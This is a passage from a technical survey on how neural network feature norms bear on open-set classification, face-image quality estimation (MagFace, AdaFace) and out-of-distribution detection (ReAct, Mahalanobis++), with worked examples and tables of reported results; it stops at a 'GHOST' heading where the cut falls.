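Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, built three tests of increasing difficulty. The first uses 116 kinds of dog as known classes, other four-legged animals as known unknowns, and images without animals as unknown test images. The second uses 30 kinds of hunting dog as known classes, other hunting dogs as known unknowns, and other four-legged animals as unknown test images. The third draws all three groups from the same mixture of animals, plants and objects.

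*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) trained ResNet-50s on these tests. Each cell lists the CCR at 10% FPR for plain softmax, a background class and the Entropic loss, in that order, with MSP as the score.

| Test | New images of the known-unknown classes | Images of entirely new classes |
|---|---|---|
| All dogs | 44.1% / 61.9% / 68.4% | 55.0% / 54.7% / 66.7% |
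| Hunting dogs | 33.9% / 46.8% / 60.6% | 44.0% / 39.7% / 47.6% |
| Mixed classes | 43.3% / 55.8% / 65.6% | 54.0% / 54.9% / 56.8% |

Networks trained with the Entropic loss scored more than 22 points higher than plain softmax networks on classes used as known unknowns in training. On new classes, the gain was 12 points in the easiest test and less than four in the others. The networks had mostly learned to reject particular classes, and this ability carried over to new classes only when they were very different from the known ones.

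Even in the easiest test, the gain depended on the score. At an FPR of 1%, the Entropic loss raised the CCR on new classes from 31.9% to 40.8% with MSP. Scoring the plain network by its maximum logit gave 50.3% without any known unknowns, and the Entropic loss did not improve on that (49.6%).

### When known classes collapse too

Van den Bergh and colleagues call the shortening of known classes' features "magnitude collapse". They tested the Objectosphere loss and Outlier Exposure. Outlier Exposure is a widely used training method that they regard as essentially the Entropic loss with a smaller weight on the known unknowns.

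The collapse can happen when a network cannot tell class 1 from some known unknowns. Suppose each group supplies half of the images with features in that direction. In the three-class example, J_E is then lowest when class 1 has a probability of two thirds, which corresponds to a norm of 0.92. Without the known unknowns, a longer feature vector would always lower J_E. Letters are useful for training a digit classifier because they resemble digits, but this similarity can also shrink the feature norms of the digits they resemble.

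The original Objectosphere penalty would partly counteract this collapse, because for an equal mixture of known inputs and known unknowns it is lowest at a norm of ξ/2. But van den Bergh and colleagues, like Balytskyi and colleagues, give the penalty for known inputs as max(ξ − ‖h‖², 0), with the norm squared inside the bracket. This version pushes known features outward with a force proportional to their norm, so it has no effect at the origin. In an equal mixture, it exactly cancels the inward pull on the known unknowns at any norm below √ξ. This version may have made the collapse worse, but it cannot be the only cause, because features also collapsed under Outlier Exposure, which has no such penalty.

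To reproduce the effect on a small scale, the team trained digit classifiers with the letters a to m as known unknowns. The letters "i" and "l" resemble a 1, while "g" and "q" resemble a 9. At a threshold chosen on validation images, the CCR for the digit 1 ranged from 58.1% to 88.7% under the Objectosphere loss, depending on the score, compared with 94.1% to 97.6% under plain cross-entropy. The digit 9's features also moved towards the origin, but its CCR was slightly higher than under cross-entropy, so shorter features do not always make a class harder to recognise.

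Van den Bergh and colleagues recommend returning to the background class. A network needs reasonably long features for known unknowns to give them a high probability for the extra output, and this counteracts the collapse. The feature norms of known unknowns still ended up below those of known images. The table compares results on two measures. The first is the area under the OSCR curve, and the second is the average of the CCR and the share of unknown images rejected, at a threshold fixed on validation images. The CIFAR test used MSP. The ImageNet tests used GHOST, which divides the top logit by a measure of how far the features deviate from those typical of the predicted class.

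| Training | CIFAR, 50 unknown classes, area | Hunting dogs, area | Mixed classes, area | Hunting dogs, fixed threshold | Mixed classes, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.4% | 69.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Background class | 96.3% | 72.2% | 79.6% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.2% | 67.6% | 77.8% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Objectosphere | 96.2% | 68.1% | 78.3% | 70.2% | 74.9% |

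All three ways of using known unknowns helped greatly on CIFAR, but only the background class improved the area under the curve on the two harder ImageNet tests. With a fixed threshold, that advantage disappeared, and the two losses that shorten features did much worse than plain cross-entropy. The validation images include the known-unknown classes but no new ones, so a threshold that suits those images is probably too lenient for new classes.

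The background class had performed worse than the Entropic loss in Bisgin and colleagues' experiments. They had reduced the weight of the background class's training images so that together they counted as much as one known class, but the Entropic loss gave every known unknown full weight. Van den Bergh and colleagues describe no such reduction, which may explain much of the reversal.

Other recent methods, such as the COSTARR score from Rabinowitz and colleagues, do not change how the network is trained, so they do not require choosing known unknowns. However, they cannot separate known and unknown images whose features already overlap.

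## Why does the norm track image quality in face recognition?

Most face recognition systems compare two photographs by the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, which face researchers call embeddings. If the cosine is above a threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' norms, so the norm can vary from image to image without changing any match.

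Engineers usually train face recognition networks as ordinary classifiers, with one class per person. Most of the people a system later compares are not among those classes, so engineers discard the final layer after training and keep only the features.

### Fixing the norm

Ranjan and colleagues found that, with plain softmax training, features had large norms for clear frontal faces and small norms for blurred faces in extreme poses. They tested this on IJB-A, a difficult collection of photographs and video frames. They took sets of images, each showing one person, and sorted them into three groups by norm, which were below 90, between 90 and 150, and above 150. Matching was very poor when both sets had norms below 90 and best when both had norms above 150.

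They blamed the loss, which a network can lower by lengthening the features of easy faces while neglecting the rare hard ones. Their remedy was to minimise cross-entropy under the constraint

‖h‖ = α for every training image

As in T2FNorm, the network rescales each feature vector to a fixed length before classification, so lengthening the features of easy faces no longer lowers the loss.

With α = 1, accuracy on LFW's mostly clear faces was only 86.4%, because such short vectors cannot produce confident predictions among thousands of people. When the network learned α during training, the resulting value was large, which let the network go back to fitting the easy faces. A smaller fixed value worked better, and the method's best result on LFW was 99.78%.

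Many later face losses keep this normalisation. The vector's length before the division is still available, as in the normalised classifiers described earlier, and two well-known methods use it.

### MagFace

The first builds on ArcFace, a popular loss that normalises features and adds a margin m to the angle between a face and its own class weight. With the usual margin of 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, a face at 40 degrees from its class weight is scored against the other classes as if it were at 69 degrees. This forces the network to pack each person's faces closer together.

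Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *MagFace*, let the margin depend on the norm, a = ‖h‖. Their loss for a face of person c is

L = −log [exp(s cos(θ_c + m(a))) / (exp(s cos(θ_c + m(a))) + Σ exp(s cos θ_j))] + λ g(a)

The sum runs over all the other people j, and s is a fixed scale of 64. The norm must lie between 10 and 110. In the setting that worked best in the paper's comparison, m(a) rises linearly from 0.40 to 0.80 over that range. The regulariser is g(a) = 1/a + a/110², which falls as the vector gets longer, and its weight λ is 35.

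A longer vector therefore earns a smaller penalty but faces a larger margin. An easy face can afford the larger margin and a hard one cannot. The slope of the loss shows the trade-off:

dL/da = (1 − p) s sin(θ_c + m(a)) m′(a) + λ g′(a)

Here p is the probability of the correct person after the margin is applied. The first term is the penalty from the growing margin, and the second is the reward for length, which is negative below a norm of 110. At a norm of 10, a large enough λ makes the reward outweigh the penalty, so the slope is negative. At 110 the reward is zero, so the slope is positive. Both terms increase steadily in between, so the slope crosses zero exactly once and the loss is lowest at a single norm. A face closer to its own class has a higher p and a smaller sine, which reduces the penalty and moves that norm upwards.

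Suppose, for example, that there are 85,000 people, as in Meng and colleagues' training set, and that the face's feature vector is at right angles to everyone else's class weight.

| Angle to own class | Best norm | Margin at that norm |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 102 | 44° |
| 40° | 68 | 36° |
| 50° | 32 | 28° |
| 60° | 12 | 23° |

Real norms varied much less. In a network trained with this setting, margins ran from 0.46 to 0.53, corresponding to norms of about 25 to 43. The network computes every norm from shared weights, so it cannot set each face's norm to its optimum, and the other classes are not all at right angles.

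The proof also has gaps. It requires θ_c + m(a) to stay below 90 degrees, which the team justifies by treating the angles between a face and the class weights as uniformly distributed. In 512 dimensions, random directions are nearly all close to 90 degrees apart, so the condition could fail for a face too degraded to resemble its own class. The proof also requires λ to be at least 26 in the setting above, where the team used 35. They also used 35 for two of the other margin ranges they tried, which would need at least 42 and 87.

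The norm is also useful for recognition. IJB-C, a larger successor to IJB-A, often has several images of one person, and systems usually average the images' unit-length features. Adding the raw features instead gives longer vectors more weight. At a threshold that accepts one in a million pairs of different people, ArcFace accepted 85.7% of genuine pairs, MagFace 89.3%, and MagFace with this weighting 90.2%.

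Meng and colleagues doubted that ordinary training provides such a signal. In their plain softmax network, a training face's loss was almost unrelated to its norm. In ArcFace, easy faces had widely varying norms. These findings fit poorly with the result from Ranjan and colleagues, though Meng's team measured training loss and Ranjan's measured matching accuracy on new images.

### AdaFace

Kim, Jain and Liu (2022), in *AdaFace*, were more optimistic about the norm that training produces by itself. They used it to deal with faces too degraded for anyone to identify. Such faces always look like hard examples, so if a loss stresses hard examples, the network may try to fit them by clothing colour or image resolution. Kim and colleagues wanted to stress hard faces only when the image is good.

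They first standardise the norm against the running mean μ and standard deviation σ of recent training batches:

q = 0.33 × (‖h‖ − μ) / σ, limited to between −1 and 1

The score for the correct person is then

64 × [cos(θ_c − 0.4q) − 0.4q − 0.4]

At q = −1 this is ArcFace with a margin of 0.4. At q = 0 it is CosFace, an earlier loss that subtracts a constant from the cosine. For positive q, the angular margin becomes negative.

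The effect on training comes from how strongly the bracket responds to a change in cos θ_c, which is cos(0.4q) − cot θ_c × sin(0.4q). This number multiplies the usual gradient factor, 1 − p, which already favours hard faces. With μ = 20 and σ = 4, it takes these values:

| Feature norm | q | Easy face (30°) | Hard face (70°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −0.50 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
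| 26 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The norm here changes the balance between easy and hard faces of similar quality. The hard face gets 1.4 times the weight of the easy one when both vectors are long, but only 0.8 times when both are short. The hard face with the short vector still has a larger multiplier than the hard face with the long vector, and this reverses only beyond 90 degrees.

In MagFace, training adjusts the norm itself. AdaFace treats q as a constant during backpropagation, so the gradients do not push the network to shorten a vector to get an easier margin.

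Kim and colleagues checked that the norm reflects quality by comparing it with BRISQUE, an algorithm that estimates visual quality from pixel statistics. Across 1,534 training images, the correlation was 0.52, so one measure accounts for about 27% of the variance in the other. Networks trained with ArcFace and AdaFace showed similar correlations. Many of the faces with the shortest features never received a high probability for the right person during training.

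AdaFace ranked the right person first for 68.2% of images in TinyFace, a set of low-resolution faces. CurricularFace, a loss that gradually shifts its emphasis to hard faces, did so for 63.7%. The norm's contribution is harder to determine. In a smaller experiment on surveillance video, the average score was 35.4 when AdaFace used the norm to estimate image quality, 35.2 when it used the probability p and 34.6 when it used BRISQUE. In another, AdaFace and CurricularFace both scored 41.0 on surveillance video. When the team randomly cropped, blurred and recoloured some training faces, AdaFace scored 41.8 and CurricularFace 40.8. The method seems to help mainly when the training set contains many poor images.

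ArcFace's loss doesn't depend on feature length, so the quality signal in its norms must have another source. *FROQ* (Babnik, Jain and colleagues, 2025) suggests that filters trained mostly on fairly clear faces respond most strongly to clear faces. This is close to the familiarity hypothesis, since blur removes the patterns that the filters detect. Nobody has separated this cause from others, such as the growth in norm caused by gradient steps at right angles to the feature vector.

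### Throwing out the worst images

A good quality score should identify the images that cause recognition errors. The standard test removes the lowest-scoring images step by step and measures the error on the rest. The error is usually the share of pairs of images of the same person that the system rejects, at a threshold that accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people.

Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10 of 100 genuine pairs. Removing the lowest-scoring images eliminates 20 pairs, including 6 of the 10 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5% (4 of 80). If the rate falls linearly, it averages 7.5% over this range, or 0.75 of its starting value. A ratio of 1 would mean that the score did not help.

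The next table gives this measure for the first 20% of images removed, with AdaFace as the recognition network. The last three rows are estimators built specifically to predict image quality. CR-FIQA, for example, predicts how much closer a face is to its own class than to the nearest other class. The CFP-FP dataset pairs frontal faces with profiles, and XQLFW pairs high-quality images with low-quality ones.

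| Quality score | LFW | CFP-FP | XQLFW | IJB-C | Mean of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace norm | 0.735 | 0.632 | 0.958 | 0.915 | 0.824 |
| Norms of chosen hidden layers (FROQ) | 0.754 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.798 | 0.788 |
| CR-FIQA | 0.755 | 0.504 | 0.833 | 0.796 | 0.766 |
| CLIB-FIQA | 0.762 | 0.479 | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.766 |
| eDifFIQA | 0.751 | 0.490 | 0.759 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

The MagFace norm was the best of these five on LFW, where most images are good, and nearly useless on XQLFW, where quality matters most. *ViT-FIQA* (Atzori, Boutros and Damer, 2025) found the same weakness with ArcFace as the recognition network. Over the whole range of removal rates, the area under the error curve on XQLFW was 0.40 for the MagFace norm and 0.19 for eDifFIQA. The overall averages for the two methods are much closer (0.025 and 0.022) because they exclude XQLFW.

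The second row of the table shows that choosing which layers to use can improve a norm's performance. FROQ uses 500 calibration faces to choose four or five hidden layers of the recognition network itself, then averages their L2 norms. A third of those faces had to be artificially degraded. Without that step, the mean worsened from 0.788 to 0.861.

An image that looks good is not always useful for recognition. A sharp photograph of someone in profile may be harder to match than a slightly grainy frontal one. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compared AdaFace norms on XQLFW with three dedicated estimators of usefulness. The norm rose with estimated usefulness among low-scoring faces but fell among high-scoring ones. Removing images by BRISQUE score increased recognition errors, which makes agreement with BRISQUE weaker evidence that the norm measures useful quality. FunFace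 therefore adds a measure like CR-FIQA's to AdaFace's norm when it sets the margin. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) similarly argues that blur, occlusion and lighting can distort quality estimates based on the norm alone.

MagFace is nevertheless in official use. OFIQ, free software for checking face photographs, is the reference implementation of the international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5:2025, according to *OFIQ*, a guide from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and policing databases. OFIQ's overall quality score comes from a MagFace network (Busch, 2024, *Face Image Quality Assessment*). *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) tested this score on heavily compressed faces and found it worse than a ViT-FIQA model on greyscale images but better on colour ones.

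### Poor image, stranger or no face?

A feature vector with a small norm could come from a bad photograph of an enrolled person, a clear photograph of a stranger, or a picture with no face in it. An airport gate should take another photograph in the first case, call an officer in the second, and do nothing in the third.

The feature norm from an ordinary face network cannot be used to tell whether someone is enrolled, because it depends only on the photograph and the network's weights. Enrolling a stranger does not change the norm of their photograph. An adapter trained on the enrolled people could in principle make the norm depend on enrolment, as the Objectosphere adapters of Vareto and colleagues were meant to do.

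A face can also be unfamiliar because the person is absent from the training set. The evidence suggests that a clear photograph of such a person still produces a large norm. Meng and colleagues found that most LFW faces had large norms, though LFW and the training set both feature public figures, so some people may appear in both. With 85,000 training classes, the network has to learn features that vary across faces in general, and a new face has many of these features. Meng and colleagues did not compare equally clear photographs of people inside and outside the training set, so a small difference could remain.

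The norm is also poor at separating low-quality face images from images with no face. In IJB-C, images with MagFace norms near 15 showed either no face or a very noisy one. Huang and colleagues found that images without faces were closer to their singularity point than poor face images were, but they used a different network and measured distance from that point, not from the origin.

The norm also doesn't show what is wrong with a face image. The distribution of MagFace norms on CFP-FP had two peaks, near 28 for profiles and 34 for frontal views. A norm of 28 could therefore come from a sharp profile or a somewhat blurred frontal view.

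Recognising that a face belongs to a stranger requires comparing it with the enrolled people. A long vector that matches nobody is good evidence of a clear photograph of a stranger, but a short one that matches nobody could come from any of the three cases. Even for clear images, there are better tests than a simple threshold on similarity. On LFW, *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther and Cruz, 2017) got better results with an extreme value machine, which estimates the probability that a face belongs to each enrolled person. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) checks where the best-matching person's other enrolled photographs rank in the search results. They should also rank near the top if the match is right, and are more likely to be scattered further down if the face belongs to a stranger who happens to resemble one photograph.

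## When do unfamiliar inputs produce large norms?

In face recognition networks, low-quality images and images without faces tend to have short feature vectors. In other networks, inputs quite unlike the training data can have long feature vectors, sometimes longer than those of familiar images. The simplest cause is that the input contains large numbers.

### Scaling the input

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive factor α multiplies its output by α, and multiplication by a weight matrix has the same property. In a ReLU network without biases, the factor therefore passes through every layer to the feature vector:

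h(αx) = σ(W_L … σ(W₁ αx)) = α σ(W_L … σ(W₁ x)) = α h(x)

Doubling every pixel value doubles the feature norm and every logit, whatever the image shows. In the earlier three-class example, a vector of norm 2 that points towards class 1 grows to norm 4, and the probability of class 1 rises from 0.909 to 0.995. Halving the original pixel values lowers the probability to 0.69. A norm-based detector would therefore rate a bright copy of a picture as more familiar than a dim one. The theorem from Kang, Setlur and colleagues also needs its limit on the length of the input because of this scaling.

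With biases the relation is no longer exact, but very large inputs still produce very large norms. The proof comes from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, the whole network amounts to one matrix V and one constant vector a, so that the logits are Vx + a. As α grows, the scaled input αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the lead of class k over class j is

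α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

where v_k and v_j are rows of V. Only the first part grows with α. If the lead is 0.5α − 2 in a two-class network, class k has a probability of 0.18 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.9997 at α = 20. In almost every direction, some class approaches a probability of 1, as long as no two rows of V are identical. Dividing the logits by a temperature only postpones this.

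Hein and colleagues stated the result for confidence, but it also applies to feature norms. The final layer's weights are fixed, so the top logit's lead over the others can grow without limit only if the feature norm does. The result also applies to ResNets with batch normalisation, because batch normalisation is a fixed multiplication and addition after training. It does not apply to networks with a final LayerNorm, because LayerNorm limits the L2 norm of the features however large the input is.

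Real images cannot grow in this way, because pixel values have a maximum. A photograph that contains a pure white pixel cannot be scaled up at all. To test how much protection this limit gives, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident about them, then moved all values back into the permitted range. The last two columns give the share of these corrected images on which the network was still more than 95% confident.

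| Training data | Median factor needed, ordinary training | Still overconfident, ordinary training | Still overconfident, with noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Multiplying a noise image by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values above the maximum, and these are then set to the maximum. The images that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was confident about were therefore almost white, with scattered darker specks. Limiting pixel values keeps the norms bounded, but a network can still be confident about meaningless images.

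The last column comes from networks that also trained on noise images. For each noise image, a search looked for the nearby variant that produced the highest confidence, and the loss penalised that confidence. Scaling still made these networks overconfident before the correction, as the theorem predicts, though for the digit network it now took a median factor of 3 × 10¹⁵. People can also craft inputs to raise a network's familiarity scores.

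### A few very strong activations

An unfamiliar image with ordinary pixel values can still produce a few extremely high activations. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found this in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each unit's activation, averaged over many images, was similar across units for ImageNet, but for the nature photographs of iNaturalist the averages varied much more and some were very high. Three other unfamiliar datasets showed the same skewed pattern.

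Their remedy, ReAct, limits every activation to a maximum c before the network computes its logits:

h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

Suppose the clipping threshold c is 1. Clipping leaves a familiar vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, with a norm of 2. It changes an unfamiliar vector (0.2, 5, 0, 0.2) to (0.2, 1, 0, 0.2), which reduces its norm from 5.0 to 1.04 and makes it the shorter of the two.

Sun and colleagues set c at a percentile of the activations on familiar images. The table shows energy score results for the ResNet-50, averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets.

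| Percentile | c | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | – | 58.4% | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.6% | 90.5% | 75.1% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.4% | 92.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.4% | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.5% | 89.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.6% | 74.1% | 67.1% |

Clipping at the 99th percentile changes only 1% of the activations on familiar images, yet it lowered FPR95 by almost 14 points. A small number of very high activations evidently caused many of the false positives. Lower cutoffs eventually remove useful information from familiar images too. A system can avoid the resulting loss of accuracy by clipping features only for detection and using the original features to classify the images it accepts.

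Clipping works even if familiar and unfamiliar activations have the same typical value, as long as the unfamiliar ones vary more. Sun and colleagues modelled activations as normal distributions with negative values set to zero. With a centre of 0.5 and a cutoff of 1, clipping lowers the average activation by 0.04 when the standard deviation is 0.5, and by 0.20 when it is 1. Skew towards high values increases the reduction. Clipping also limits the norm, so with 2,048 features and a cutoff of 1, no feature vector can be longer than about 45, however large the input.

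Spikes in a few activations do not necessarily make the whole feature vector long, because the other activations may be weak. Sun and colleagues reported activations, not norms. Liu and Qin found that the L1 norm was usually smaller for unfamiliar images in an ImageNet ResNet-50. Spikes affect the L2 norm more than the L1 norm because the L2 norm squares each activation. That may be why Liu and Qin's detector did worse with the L2 norm.

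Sun and colleagues proposed that the spikes may occur because batch normalisation applies the statistics of familiar images to unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues blame the same mismatch for overactive last blocks. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the statistics on a batch of iNaturalist images, the spikes disappeared, which is good evidence that the mismatch contributes to them. AUROC also rose from 90.0% to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct. This increase is harder to interpret, because the network processed familiar and unfamiliar images with different statistics, which gave it information that no real detector would have.

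Batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation. Networks with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately, had similarly erratic activations. So did networks with weight normalisation, which rescales weights instead of activations. ReAct reduced average FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalisation and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalisation. Spikes seem to matter less in small networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, clipping lowered the energy score's FPR95 by less than three points.

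### Longer vectors for ordinary photographs

In some large models, ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things can have long feature vectors, as noise and spikes can. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein plotted norms for ImageNet images, unfamiliar photographs from NINCO, and simple artificial images such as noise, using a range of publicly available ImageNet networks, some pre-trained on larger datasets. The NINCO photographs often had larger norms than the ImageNet images, with or without pre-training. The artificial images had fairly small norms in most of the networks.

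*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024) independently reports larger norms for unknown images in modern large networks. To correct for this, its method divides the logits by the feature norm before converting them into probabilities. Ignoring biases, this reduces each logit to ‖w_c‖ cos θ_c, which no longer grows with the feature norm.

Müller and Hein suggest that earlier reports of short unfamiliar vectors came mostly from simple networks with very long training. They add that detectors such as the negative-aware norm may need special training schemes. The explanations from small networks do not obviously predict that NINCO photographs would have larger norms than ImageNet images. NINCO photographs show real objects in detail, and a network with a thousand classes has learned features for many such details, so the photographs may well contain familiar features.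 But that would explain norms as large as those of ImageNet images more easily than larger ones.

The reversal is not universal, even among modern models. In SwinV2-B, one of Müller and Hein's main examples, a large share of the NINCO photographs had comparatively small norms. Earlier ImageNet results were also mixed. Norm-sensitive scores did well on some large benchmarks, but the plain L1 norm performed close to chance in Park and colleagues' network.

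### Four transformers with the same architecture

Norms can differ greatly even between networks with the same architecture. Müller and Hein compared four ViT-B/16 networks that were trained differently, dividing each network's norms by their average to put them on the same scale. In three of the networks, the norms of familiar images varied widely within and between classes. The fourth, trained with a combination of augmentation and regularisation called *augreg*, had nearly uniform norms.

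One of the other three, *augreg2*, started from the same pre-trained weights as the augreg network and differed only in its fine-tuning on ImageNet, which used different learning rates and image alterations. The augreg2 network was slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), but its norms varied far more. Fine-tuning alone can therefore change the distribution of norms without lowering accuracy.

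Feature norms can still differ after the final LayerNorm in these transformers because, after standardising a vector, it multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. For example, the standardised vectors (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41) both have norm 2. If the learned factors are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first vector's norm becomes 4.5 and the second's stays at 2.

### How a zero vector can pass as familiar

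Varying norms also cause trouble for detectors that do not use the norm as their score. The Mahalanobis method measures the distance from a feature vector h to each class mean μ_c as

d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and uses the smallest of these distances. The matrix Σ describes how the features vary around their class means, averaged over all the classes. The method works best if the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and all the clouds have the same shape.

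If the clouds had these properties, the norms within a class would be nearly constant in a high-dimensional space. Müller and Hein checked this in SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 features. When they drew artificial features from the fitted clouds, the norms within each class hardly varied, whereas the norms of the real training images varied much more and had long tails.

In SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the images were familiar. Müller and Hein attribute this to differences in average norm between classes. To see how this can happen, suppose that along one direction class A has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, while class B has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 7. With equally many images in each class, the averaged variance is (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so the shared standard deviation is 5. The origin is then only 0.8 shared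 standard deviations from class A's mean, although it is 4 of class A's own standard deviations away. An ordinary class B image at 27 is 1.4 shared standard deviations from its class mean, so the origin looks more familiar than that image does. An unfamiliar vector at 40 is easy to reject because it is 4 shared standard deviations from class B's mean, the nearer of the two.

This error is more likely when the feature space has many dimensions. The average d_c between a training image and its own class mean equals the number of features, which is 1,024 in SwinV2-B. A vector at the origin has none of the scatter that produces this value, so it will usually pass as familiar if its d_c to at least one class mean is below about a thousand.

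Müller and Hein tested the effect of length by multiplying the feature vectors of NINCO images by a factor and leaving those of ImageNet images unchanged. At the original length, the Mahalanobis method had an FPR95 of 58.2%. At twice the original length, it rejected every NINCO image. At about half the original length, it accepted all of them, and it still did as the factor fell to zero, where every NINCO image had the same vector. A detector that uses the norm as its score would instead accept the lengthened vectors and reject the zero vectors.

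The same weakness explains some surprising failures on artificial images. A set of 17 simple tests for ImageNet detectors includes noise and images of a single colour. Such images contain little variation, so they tend to produce weak activations and short feature vectors. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis method failed 5 of the tests with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-pretrained ViT. A simple threshold on the norm could have caught many of these images.

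### Dividing out the norm in 44 models

*Mahalanobis++* divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and Σ, and does the same to the feature vector of each test image. With this change, the detector passed all 17 tests in all three networks. In SwinV2-B, FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

The table compares five ViT-B/16s. The augreg network had the lowest FPR95 without normalisation, and it was the only one that normalisation made worse.

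| Training of the ViT-B/16 | Accuracy on ImageNet | FPR95 on NINCO, original features | FPR95 on NINCO, normalised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 84.5% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| augreg2 | 85.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| Original recipe | 81.8% | 35.6% | 31.6% |
| MIIL recipe | 84.3% | 56.2% | 35.4% |
| CLIP pre-training | 86.2% | 57.2% | 35.8% |

Müller and Hein attribute the difference to how well a single Σ fits all the classes. They measured how far the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared variances, where zero is a perfect match. Normalisation lowered this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B and from 0.14 to 0.07 in the augreg2 network. In the augreg network it was already 0.05 and did not change. The better fit also spread the errors on familiar images more evenly across classes. At the usual 95% threshold, the original detector rejected ImageNet images from 634 of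 the 1,000 classes, and the normalised one rejected images from 728.

Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis method for 41 of 44 ImageNet networks tested on five unfamiliar datasets. The exceptions were two augreg transformers and a ResNet-50. The next table gives average FPR95 for some of these networks. The energy score keeps the norm, so it is a useful comparison.

| Network | Energy | Energy with ReAct | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis |
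|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L14 (the most accurate) | 22.6% | 22.4% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, pre-trained | 27.0% | 26.5% | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| SwinV2-B, pre-trained | 35.5% | 30.9% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 33.7% | 36.0% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 47.3% | 42.1% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of all 44 | 53.0% | 51.0% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

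In 30 of the 44 networks, the normalised method was the best detector tested. It also lowered the average FPR95 of eight CIFAR-100 networks from 52.5% to 44.1%.

ReAct's large gain in the original ResNet-50 did not recur in most of these networks. On average, it lowered the energy score's FPR95 by only two points. The ResNet-50 trained without contrastive learning was more accurate than the one Sun and colleagues used (80.9% against 75.1%), but the energy score with ReAct accepted nearly every unfamiliar image in that network. The reason may be the compressed features that Krumpl and colleagues found after a modern training recipe.

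The gains from normalisation show that the Mahalanobis method handles the norm badly when classes differ in average norm. The norm may still contain information about familiarity, so a separate norm term, like Liu and Qin's, could be useful.

### Density estimates on normalised features

The same step helps detectors that make no assumption about the shape of the clouds. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* uses a normalising flow, an invertible network f that learns to turn familiar feature vectors into samples from a simple bell-shaped distribution q. The density of a feature vector is then

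p(h) = q(f(h)) × |det(∂f/∂h)|

The second factor accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around h. The detector rejects inputs with low density. Without normalisation, these can include familiar images with very long vectors. The table gives AUROC for two networks trained on ImageNet. Swin-T is a small transformer related to SwinV2-B.

| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, normalised | Swin-T, original | Swin-T, normalised |
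|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 87.0% | 98.2% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| iNaturalist | 49.8% | 81.8% | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| SUN (scenes) | 60.2% | 78.6% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Places (scenes) | 58.9% | 72.5% | 79.6% | 77.0% |

Normalisation improved the ResNet-50's detection of iNaturalist images from chance to moderately good. The gains were smaller for Swin-T, and its detection of scenes became slightly worse. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, normalisation raised AUROC from 85.6% to 96.5% on house numbers and from 57.7% to 85.9% on CIFAR-100.

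In the CIFAR-10 network, when the flow did not use vector length, the images with more common directions also tended to have longer vectors. Norm and direction therefore gave partly the same information about familiarity in that network. This is a reason to be careful about discarding the norm in small networks, even if a density estimator works better without it.

With the ResNet-50, the normalised density detector beat ReAct on textures (98.2% against 90.4%) but did much worse on iNaturalist (81.8% against 96.4%). In feature space, unusual textures seem to differ in direction from ImageNet images more than iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals do.

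### GHOST

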